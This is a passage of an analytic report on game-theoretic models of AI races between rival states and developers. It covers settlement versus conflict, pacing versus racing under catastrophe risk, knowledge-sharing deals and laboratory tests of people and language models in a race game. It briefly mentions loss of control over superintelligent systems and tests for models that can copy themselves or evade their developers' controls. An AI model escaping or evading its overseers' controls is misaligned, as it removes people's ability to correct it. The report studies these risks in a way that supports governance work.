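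*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models rivals in conflict over time. In the model, rivals waste more when they value the future more, when they start with more resources, when those resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective.

Their rivals had no option to settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) added one in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, and found that two sides might still go to war even if neither misjudged the other. Settling is better in the short run because war is destructive. But a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage, whose rewards compound.

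### Fighting once to stop paying for arms

Suppose two rivals share something that yields 1 each round. If they settle, each takes half and spends 0.1 on arms, because neither trusts the other enough to disarm. Each then gets 0.4 a round, worth 0.4/(1 − δ) in total.

If either side fights, both still pay for arms in that round, the fighting destroys 0.4 of the yield, and each has an even chance of winning. The winner takes the remaining 0.6 and the whole yield in every later round. The loser gets nothing and can never fight again, so the winner no longer needs arms. On average, fighting brings each side 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the first round and 0.5 in each later round, or

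0.2 + 0.5δ/(1 − δ).

Compared with settling, fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.2 now and raises it by 0.1 in every later round. Fighting is therefore better when 0.1δ/(1 − δ) > 0.2, or δ > 2/3.

The two imaginary governments from the start of this report behave differently when an early lead lasts. The patient one (δ = 0.90), which kept to grim trigger in the ordinary repeated game, now fights because it expects 4.7 from fighting and 4.0 from settling. The impatient one (δ = 0.48), which broke its agreement in the ordinary game, now settles.

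The gain from fighting comes from saving on arms, not from the winner's large prize, because with even odds each side still expects half the yield after a fight. If the two sides settle, they spend 0.2 between them on arms in every round, while a fight destroys 0.4 once. If δ is above 2/3, they expect more in total from fighting, so no division of the yield can make both sides prefer to settle.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014) give the general condition in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. If a fight destroys D and the two sides together spend E on arms in each round, fighting pays when

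δ > D/(D + E).

The sides' chances of winning do not affect the result, because a settlement can give the stronger side a larger share. The table shows results for different values of the other numbers in the example.

| Arms per side, each round | Yield destroyed by fighting | Fighting pays when δ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

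In an AI race, "arms" would include whatever each side spends to avoid falling behind, such as spending on chips and electricity. The more each side has to spend, the more attractive it is to end the rivalry by winning. Growth has a similar effect. If the yield and the cost of arms both grow by 10% a round, the threshold in the first row falls from 0.67 to 0.61.

Both sides would be better off if they could disarm. Each would then get 0.5 a round, and fighting at even odds would be worse at any δ. But if one side could secretly arm and be certain of winning, it would get 0.5 in the first round, the same as under peace, and 1 instead of 0.5 in every later round. The victim could never punish it. Aschenbrenner compares AI limits to complete nuclear disarmament because of the same problem.

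### How long the lead has to last

The example takes the extreme case in which the loser never recovers. Suppose instead that the winner is certain to dominate the next round, and that in each later round the loser has a chance r of recovering. Once the loser recovers, the two sides settle as equals. Fighting is then the better choice when δ > 2/(3 − 2r).

| Chance of recovery per round (r) | Average length of dominance | Fighting pays when δ is above |
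|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forever | 0.67 |
| 10% | 10 rounds | 0.71 |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 0.80 |
| 50% | 2 rounds | Never |

Patience can therefore be dangerous even when a lead is temporary. In this example, a lead that lasts ten rounds on average is nearly as tempting as a permanent one. McBride and Skaperdas likewise report that their main result holds when a side must lose several smaller conflicts before it drops out.

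The winner must also be able to stop spending. If it had to spend 0.2 a round to keep the loser down, as much as both sides together had spent on arms before, fighting would save nothing. A country that won an AI race might well have to keep spending to watch everyone else for secret projects. Fighting would also not be worthwhile, however patient the two sides were, if it reduced the yield by a fifth in every later round. The possibility of such lasting damage is one reason to be careful about applying the example to nuclear powers.

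### When both sides choose how much to arm

Spending on arms was fixed in these calculations, but a government that values the future also has more reason to arm. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) let each side choose its own spending in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, an earlier version of their paper. In the simplest case, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined arms. Each side then spends a quarter of what the winner stands to gain. With the example's yield of 1, of which a fight destroys 0.4, that comes to

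¼[0.6 + δ/(1 − δ)].

At a δ of 0.5, each side spends 0.4 on arms. This rises to 2.4 at 0.9, more than twice the yield of a round, and to 4.9 at 0.95. Since settling would mean arming again in every round, fighting becomes worthwhile once δ reaches about 0.39, instead of 0.67. If arms have less influence on who wins, both sides spend less and the threshold rises.

This is consistent with the folk theorem, which assumes that a victim can still punish a breach. When the loser survives, there may be both peaceful and violent equilibria. McBride and Skaperdas think the violent equilibria are the better prediction in that case because they require only simple strategies. Peaceful equilibria often depend on punishments that both sides would rather cancel when the time came to carry them out.

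Some evidence goes against that prediction. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden, 2014) describes an experiment in which players could produce resources or take them from each other. When the same players met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after much early conflict. To stop fighting, players first had to make themselves vulnerable and leave a defeated opponent's resources alone. So repetition can still help if a defeated player remains in the game and the winner has a chance to show restraint.

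McBride and Skaperdas also suggest that the prospect of eventual dominance kept both sides fighting in the First World War. The fighting continued after trench warfare had reached a stalemate, even though losses were enormous and each side by then knew a great deal about the other's strength. Their explanation is plausible, but the war doesn't test the theory, because leaders who feared for their own positions after a compromise peace had another reason to continue.

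### A longer future in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas tested the theory with 72 students in Los Angeles. Each pair had 100 points a round to divide, and each student chose "split" or "flip", neutral words for settling and fighting. If both chose to split, each got 20 points a round, half of the 100 points minus 30 for arms. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that.

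The computer continued each game with probability δ, which was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Fighting had a higher average payoff when δ was above 1/3.

| Chance of another round | Average points from settling | Average points from fighting | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future thus made conflict much more common. The three probabilities came from Dal Bó's experiment with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where a longer future made students cooperate more.

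Raising the chance of a second round from 0.5 to 0.75 had little effect on how often students fought, although the average gain from fighting rose from 15 points to 75. The increase in fighting was statistically significant in only one of the three sessions. Some students may have disliked the 50% chance of losing 30 points, whatever the average gain. At both 0.5 and 0.75, 54% of students fought more often than when there was no second round.

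The experiment is a fair test of whether people will risk a fight for a lasting advantage, but a much weaker one of whether threats could have kept the peace. Each student made one choice per game, and it applied to every later round, so nobody could retaliate or make peace after a scare. Above the threshold, both players could also expect more from fighting than from settling, so they faced no real dilemma.

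### An AI race in which position carries over

An early lead also lasts in the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. A single unsafe choice gains half a step, which is enough to win the 100-point prize if both players choose safely from then on. The rival can close the gap only by making an unsafe choice too.

In each round, a player who made an unsafe choice against a safe rival got 2.4 points, and the rival got 0.6. At the end, only a player who led or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of the player's choices that had been unsafe. A player who finished behind kept their points however risky their choices had been.

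The next table compares two players who are always safe with two who are always unsafe over nine rounds, the average length of a race. The last column gives the share of unsafe choices that Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*.

| Maximum risk | Average points if both are always safe | Average points if both are always unsafe | Predicted unsafe choices |
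|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99.2% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 1.9% |

At 10%, two players do slightly better by racing, so the game is close to Deadlock. At 60%, they lose more than half their points by racing, yet the model still predicts that they will race almost all the time. The most common strategy there starts with an unsafe choice and then copies the rival's last move, so two players who use it never stop racing. At 90%, the most common strategy starts with a safe choice and then copies, so two players who use it keep making safe choices.

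People did not switch so sharply. They made unsafe choices 56% of the time in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels. The 60% and 90% groups behaved much alike. After the first round, both chose unsafely somewhat less often than the 10% group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour. The evolutionary model fitted the results best when the researchers allowed for a lot of random behaviour.

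Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round tended to make more of them later, though this link weakened when the researchers took more of the race's history into account. Winners chose unsafely 16 percentage points more often than losers. Some of that gap follows from the rules, because unsafe choices move a player forward faster.

### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano made them 54% of the time, close to the human average. Three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

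The best predictor of an unsafe choice also differed between models. It was the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models, the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for people. The models varied far less from game to game than people did from person to person. At each risk level, human players covered nearly the whole range from always safe to always unsafe, while most models stayed within a narrow part of it.

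In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which resembles the human fear of falling behind. A small change to the instructions reversed this pattern. When they described the company's executive as keen on risk, the model made unsafe choices 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this thoroughly for only one, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. When the story was a technology contest, it always chose safely, at all three risk levels, but under other stories with identical rules it chose unsafely up to about a third of the time. The story affected its choices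 when the letter P stood for a safe choice and Q for an unsafe one, but not when the researchers swapped the letters.

These results are very weak evidence of how states would behave. GPT-5-nano's choices could suggest that rivals hold back and Gemini's that they race, but neither model has a country to lose or an opponent it will face again next year. Such experiments are more useful for finding faults in a game before people play it. They could also help a company or government decide whether to let a particular model make competitive decisions, provided the model is tested with the instructions it would be given in use.

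### Deals between a leader and a laggard

In an ordinary repeated game, as in RAND's model of AGI's arrival, a threat to retaliate is as strong in round 50 as in round 1. But when knowledge accumulates, a country's threat to resume racing weakens as the country falls further behind.

Stafford and Trager (2022) study this problem in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In their model, two states build up knowledge through research whose results arrive at random, so neither knows when the race will end. Smaller advances bring benefits along the way, but some cause accidents that harm both states. The first state to reach transformative AI gains a large advantage, and the other suffers a loss.

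A leader in this position might try to pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but a simple example (the numbers are not Stafford and Trager's) shows why that fails. Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and racing costs each side 10. A laggard with a 40% chance of winning expects 30 from a race, and the leader expects 50. The leader would be willing to pay 5 a round to avoid a race. But it keeps advancing while it pays, and once the laggard's chance of winning has fallen to 10%, racing is worth nothing to the laggard and the leader can stop paying. If that takes three rounds, the laggard will have received only 15 for giving up 30. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses. Paying the whole sum in advance doesn't work either, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

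Stafford and Trager propose that the leader compensate the laggard with knowledge instead. The laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research, and the leader shares other discoveries. These discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. In the example, if sharing is worth 5 a round to the laggard and keeps its chance of winning at 40%, the deal makes up for the lost race after six rounds. The two states also avoid duplicating research, and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

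Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, rivals may be able to reach a deal to avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close presumably has too good a chance of winning to give it up. One that is very far behind cannot threaten the leader with a serious race.

If smaller AI advances bring little benefit, however, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out without much persuasion. Such an exit seems unlikely for AI today, since a country has commercial and military reasons to keep developing it even if it expects to lose the race for a decisive system. If Chris McGuire is right that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, the present gap may also be too small for a deal.

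The pace of the race also depends on how much each further advance is worth. Stafford and Trager point out that one more warship matters much less to a navy with a hundred ships than to a navy with one. Once two countries can destroy each other, additional warheads also add little, so both can stop building without much risk. The race to build the first nuclear weapon was different, because a bomb was worth very little until it was finished and a great deal afterward. Stafford and Trager think AI has some features of both kinds of race but is closer to the race for the first bomb. If so, restraint may not become easier as the two sides accumulate advances.

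Stafford and Trager take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their model for sharing knowledge. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager accept that alliances also helped keep the number low, and that critics worry civilian assistance has spread knowledge useful for weapons. That worry is greater for AI, because a method that improves a medical model may also improve a military one. Powell's work on relative gains implies that a leader would refuse to share anything its rival could later turn into military force.

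Stafford and Trager find that sharing deals can survive imperfect monitoring. They argue that a leader can probably hide its discoveries only by not turning them into products, which would cost it money. But a laboratory that uses a hidden model in its own research may gain more from secrecy than from sales.

By widening the US lead, American export controls on advanced chips might make China more willing to accept such a bargain, but they might also leave China with too little leverage to hold the United States to it. A country that is behind and expects to lose its leverage has reason to use it early, perhaps by racing harder or sabotaging the leader.

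## How a shared risk of disaster changes the race

A country that falls behind has less reason to race harder if the race could ruin it. Many AI researchers think that developers could lose control of a system far more capable than people, and that the resulting disaster would strike every country, including the one that built the system. In RAND's model, a shared harm of this kind could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Researchers disagree about whether this risk would restrain real rivals, and some think it would deter nobody.

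### When building alone stops paying

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a simple model in which two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get a payoff of 0. If only one builds it, that country is certain to be first, and if both do, each has an even chance of being first. The first country loses control of its system with probability q, in which case both countries suffer the disaster.

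Suppose that winning safely is worth 10, losing to a rival's safe system is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −90. A country that builds alone gets

10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q.

If q is below 10%, this is more than the 0 from joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10%, each country prefers to hold back if the other does. But a country whose rival is building still does better to build, because the chance of disaster is the same either way and it might win. The game is then a stag hunt. In general, the threshold is q = w/(w + d), where w is the value of winning and d is the loss from a disaster.

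Hunter Ash, whom the post criticises, thinks mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. By this formula, a chance below 50% can be enough if a disaster would be worse than winning would be good.

The formula leaves out the loss from being beaten, because a country that builds alone cannot be beaten. This loss therefore never turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The table shows how sure it must be when the loss is 10 and when the loss is as bad as the disaster.

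| Chance of disaster (q) | Belief needed if losing is worth −10 | Belief needed if losing is worth −90 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

A government that fears losing the race as much as it fears disaster, and puts the chance of disaster at 20%, should build unless it is at least 80% sure that its rival will hold back. Joint restraint would be stable if both governments expected it, but few governments are that sure of a rival.

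### The argument that racing defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues explain in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. A race makes both war between great powers and loss of control over AI more likely, so rational states should prefer mutual restraint. If AI will be powerful enough to dominate every rival, as the people who most want to race believe, then losing control of it would be extremely dangerous, and a rival about to lose the race would have good reason to attack first.

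In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar argument in four steps, each with its own payoff table. They intend the numbers only to show which outcomes a country prefers.

| Step | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Add the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
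| Add the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Adding the dangers doesn't change the type of game here, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract them only when both countries race. It still makes cooperation easier to sustain in a repeated game, since it lowers the grim-trigger threshold from 0.5 to 0.33. If a country racing alone faced the same danger, T would also fall, which could produce a stag hunt without the other two steps.

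Their reasons for expecting disaster go beyond loss of control. A government might use an obedient AI system to seize power, a frightened rival might start a war, or a series of smaller shocks might overwhelm society. People might also hand over so many decisions to AI systems, one at a time, that they no longer govern themselves. Making the systems follow instructions directly addresses only loss of control.

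Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a model dangerous achieves little if the developer won't stop for fear of losing the race. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

One objection is that a country may have to race if its rival will race anyway, because most of the danger is then present whatever the country does, and holding back only makes defeat more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that starting to race makes a rival more likely to do the same. They do not say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race. They argued in 2025 that no full race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and many leading models were still free to download.

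That answer shows why restraint is worth seeking, but not that two governments would achieve it. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race example, every government builds the weapon, even though nearly all of them would prefer that neither side did.

### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two rival developers would slow down without a government forcing them to. They model firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

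Each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A developer that stops can start again, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*. A developer's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents how advanced a system people can handle safely, rises at a constant speed g, which is below a developer's top speed. While either developer's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and end both developers' profits forever. The chance of a disaster per unit of time is the hazard λ.

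A developer with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits of exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β, so both earn more when they advance together.

If both developers are at the threshold, they can "pace", meaning both advance at speed g with no risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that what happens instead depends on two cutoffs. These are easiest to see when the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

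The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster profits grow when both developers race than when both pace. A hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as slower growth, so both developers are better off pacing only if λ is at least this large. Below the cutoff, pacing can't last, because either developer can race alone and do at least as well as if both had raced, which is already better than pacing.

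The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. Suppose one developer is slightly ahead, at the threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g until the rival catches up, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its profits. Above the upper cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both developers to always race.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are hazards of 0.5 and 1. Only racing is an equilibrium below 0.5, only pacing is an equilibrium above 1, and either can be an equilibrium in between. If one unit of time is a decade, a developer that races raises its own profits by roughly 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. The table shows how the cutoffs change.

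| Case | Only racing below | Only pacing above |
|---|---|---|
| Example (g = 0.5, β = 1) | 5% a year | 10% a year |
| Faster safety progress (g = 0.9) | 1% | 2% |
| Fiercer rivalry (β = 1.9) | 0.5% | 10% |

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because developers then give up less growth by pacing themselves. When rivalry is so fierce that each developer's gain comes almost entirely at the other's expense, they gain very little by racing together, so even a small hazard makes pacing possible. But fiercer rivalry does not lower the upper cutoff, so the range of hazard levels in which the outcome depends on trust becomes much wider.

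At a hazard of 7.5% a year, the middle of the original range, developers that discount profits at 30% a year value pacing at 4.0 years of current profit and racing at 3.6. Both developers prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In another example, where the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that slows down and waits for its rival, only to find that the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed.

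Two developers can keep to pacing through a form of grim trigger, in which both race forever if either speeds up. When the hazard is never above the upper cutoff, this works whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each developer as racing. It doesn't also require a threshold for δ like the earlier one, because each developer sees the other speed up immediately, so neither has time to profit from cheating. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

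Even a hazard above the upper cutoff does not guarantee restraint from every starting point. If technology is already far ahead of safety, a pause would have to be very long and existing systems would remain dangerous throughout, so the leader may do better to keep racing. Restraint is therefore easier to establish before developers have gone far past the threshold.

### How long a model can stay hidden

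Immediate detection is unrealistic, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. Rivals learn about the model only when the company deploys it, and it produces no profit or danger before then. (This leaves out a company that uses a hidden model to speed up its own research, which may be the most worrying case.)

A developer that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can never close, since both race at full speed after the rival finds out. Pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. For the example above, their formula gives these limits:

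| Hazard | Longest delay that pacing tolerates |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% a year | 2.7 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any delay |

Cooperation can survive more secrecy when the race is more dangerous, because a cheat has less to gain from a race that will probably end in disaster. Patience also raises the limit on secrecy. At a hazard of 7.5%, the limit is 2.7 years if developers discount profits at 30% a year and 6.3 years if they discount them at 15%.

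A seven-month delay like GPT-4's would be short enough for pacing at a hazard of 6%, but not at one barely above 5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside their companies and track models before release. A shorter delay would make pacing possible in more cases, but joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is.

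### A disaster that deters nobody

David Tan reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two states each have the option to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the race. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of building it and D each side's loss from a disaster. If the second state gets a share f of the value, the payoffs are

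- **First to deploy:** (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Second:** fπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares being first with being second, leaving (1 − 2f)πV − I. If this difference is positive, the state deploys, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

For example, suppose V is 100, π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 1,000, and the second state gets no benefit. The first state to deploy then has an expected payoff of −130, and the second has −200. Each would rather be first than second, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D were 10,000, the expected payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, so being first would still be better by 70.

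Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of V in which states deploy despite expecting a loss. In this example it runs from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000, and up to about 2,500 when D is 10,000. A worse disaster enlarges the region because states expect a worse outcome from deploying but are no less willing to deploy. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid the war, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

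The size of the disaster cancels out only if a state is certain that its rival will deploy, because the state is then comparing first place with second place. But the state might see some probability p that its rival will hold back if it does. In the example, waiting is then worth −200(1 − p), and the state should wait if p is at least 35%. If D is 10,000, it should wait if p is at least 3.5%. When there is a real chance of mutual restraint, a worse disaster therefore makes restraint much easier to justify.

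Tan does assume something close to that. He says that RAND's model covers the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. His result is therefore a warning about how a race may end once trust has gone, not evidence that a shared risk of disaster can never restrain anyone.

His model has a more worrying result for states that trust their own safety work more than their rival's. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, coming second is worth −300 instead of −200, and the gap grows with D. The state should then wait only if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will too. Even if D were unlimited, it would need to be at least one-third sure. A leader who takes the danger seriously but thinks the other side is careless may be harder to restrain than in Tan's basic model.

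Tan also doubts that a smaller accident would frighten states into restraint, since it would change their estimate of D but not the prize. He would change the payoffs instead. The winner could share the gains, but in the example the loser would have to get about 49% before both states waited as long as would be best for them jointly. Developers could also be required to post a deposit and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified system. The ideal deposit would be twice the cost of the disaster to one state. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much, but he thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

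### Why the two models disagree

The two models differ mainly in what the side that comes second receives. In Tan's strict case it gets nothing, so a tiny lead decides who gets everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it keeps earning smaller profits, and a slightly larger lead brings slightly larger profits. A developer that slows down therefore gives up a little profit, while a disaster would cost it a long stream of future income.

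The two models also treat restraint differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can slow down, see whether their rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. In Tan's, states have one decisive act, and it is too late to respond once a rival has deployed. The breakout argument differed from RAND's model in the same way.

A third difference explains why Fudenberg and Koh find a level of danger at which a leader slows down even when its rival is committed to racing. In their model, the most advanced developer determines the hazard, so a leader that slows down makes the world safer at least until its rival catches up. The leader's restraint is worth more than the laggard's, because a laggard that stops does nothing to reduce the danger from the leader. In Tan's model, waiting saves nobody because the rival deploys a system that is just as dangerous.

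Commercial AI looks more like a contest for continuing profits, because the second-best developer can still sell its models. But a government that believes the next system will settle everything is in Tan's position, whatever its companies earn. If a permanent prize were within reach, speeding up once more would be worth far more than any ordinary profit, so it would take a greater risk of disaster to stop a developer.

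### How bad the disaster would have to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how much states must fear a disaster before they will hold back. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and a safe victory is worth 1. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its system is certain to be safe. The precautions slow it down, but it can still win.

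The important quantity is C, the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe victory. Each state has two thresholds for C, one at which it will pause if its rival pauses and a higher one at which it will pause even if its rival races. The next table applies the threshold formulas to several cases. "Uncertainty" (σ) measures how poorly the two sides can predict the winner from a lead in capability.

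| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 |
| Level, loser keeps 30% of the prize, σ = 0.1 | C ≥ 0.8 | C ≥ 5.9 |
| Level, winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | C ≥ 0.8 | C ≥ 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | Any C | C ≥ 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | C ≥ 3.6 | C ≥ 16.4 |

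In the first row, two evenly matched states race if they think a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, they have a trust problem. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could end civilisation would probably put this ratio, C, well above 1.6, so even a strict winner-take-all race need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

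Uncertainty about the result helps because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by less. When σ, which measures this uncertainty, is 0.1, a state that races while an evenly matched rival pauses has an 82% chance of winning. When σ is 0.2, the chance falls to 68%.

In an unequal race, the problem is instead that the leader may pause alone. It does so in the last two rows when C is between 1.4 and 3.6, even though it knows that the laggard will race. The leader is likely enough to win anyway, while the laggard has little chance unless it takes risks. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". It fits the earlier finding that players who fell behind sometimes made more unsafe choices, though the evidence for that finding was weak.

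The precise thresholds deserve little confidence, because nobody knows the right value of σ and because assuming that a pause removes all danger favors the case for pausing. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a game played once leaves out what each side learns during the race. Their more useful result is that the same disaster can deter one side but not the other.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

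Unlike the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model, real developers don't know exactly where the safety threshold is. Experiments on climate change suggest that this uncertainty could matter a great deal.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people decide how much each would pay to prevent a disaster. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost money. When players knew the threshold, most groups paid enough. Fear of the disaster had turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when players knew only that the threshold lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

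Suppose a developer gains 1 from each further step in AI, but if either developer crosses a danger line, both lose 60 each. If they know where the line is, neither will cross it. But suppose they must choose how far to go knowing only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 steps. Each step then adds 1 percentage point to the chance of disaster, so each developer loses 0.6 on average. The developer taking the step gains 1, so it keeps going, even though the combined loss of 1.2 is greater than that gain.

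If research narrowed the range to 50 steps, each step would mean a loss of 1.2 for the developer, and the developer would stop at the edge. The dividing point in this example is a range of 60 steps. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar divide in a 2014 follow-up experiment. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow enough and almost always failed when it was wider.

The same thing can happen in the model of pacing. At a hazard of 7.5% a year, developers preferred pacing, which was worth 4.0 years of profit, to racing, which was worth 3.6. If they see only a 50% chance that the hazard exists, racing is worth 4.3 on average and pacing is no longer stable, so both may race even though they fear a disaster.

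An AI race also differs from the experiments in ways that could encourage or discourage caution. Two powers each suffer half of the total damage, while members of a group of ten each suffer a tenth, so each power has more reason to be careful. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players had no rival trying to dominate them. Developers also move one step at a time, so every step that ends safely can make the next one look safer, even if the threshold for disaster is close.

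If the experiments are a good guide, evidence of where a disaster begins will do more for restraint than warnings that it would be even worse than people thought. Two governments could look for that evidence together, for example by agreeing on tests that show when a model can copy itself or evade its developers' controls. The tests would need to narrow down where the danger begins enough that neither side expects to gain from going one step further, even if they could not locate it exactly.

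## What rivals believe about winning and losing

Two governments can agree about how dangerous a race would be and still disagree about whether to join one, because they may value winning very differently. In an appendix to their paper on secure AI chips, Aarne and Petrie combine the relevant beliefs in a single inequality.

They imagine two powers that have agreed to limit AI. If both keep the agreement, each gets 1. If one breaks it, the other eventually finds out and both race. With probability d the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with 0. Otherwise one side wins and gets U, while the loser gets 0. If w is the chance that the side that cheated first goes on to win a race that avoids disaster, cheating does not pay when

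U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U is 1.5 and d is 10%, and the agreement holds as long as w is below 74%. The table shows one case in which the agreement holds and several variations on it.

| Case | U | d | w | Value of cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 | 10% | 60% | 0.81 | Holds |
| Larger prize | 2 | 10% | 60% | 1.08 | Fails |
| Slower detection | 1.5 | 10% | 80% | 1.08 | Fails |
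| Larger prize and more danger | 2 | 25% | 60% | 0.90 | Holds |

The speed of detection affects w. If the other side notices cheating at once, the cheater gets little or no head start and w stays near 50%. A long secret lead might raise w to 80% or more.

U is harder to estimate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for a state content with what it has. Their 1.5 is a compromise between the two, not a measurement of any government's views. The choice matters a great deal because, with d at 10% and U above about 2.2, cheating is the better choice even if the other side notices immediately. Each side would then expect to do better in an open race than under the agreement, which makes the game a Deadlock.

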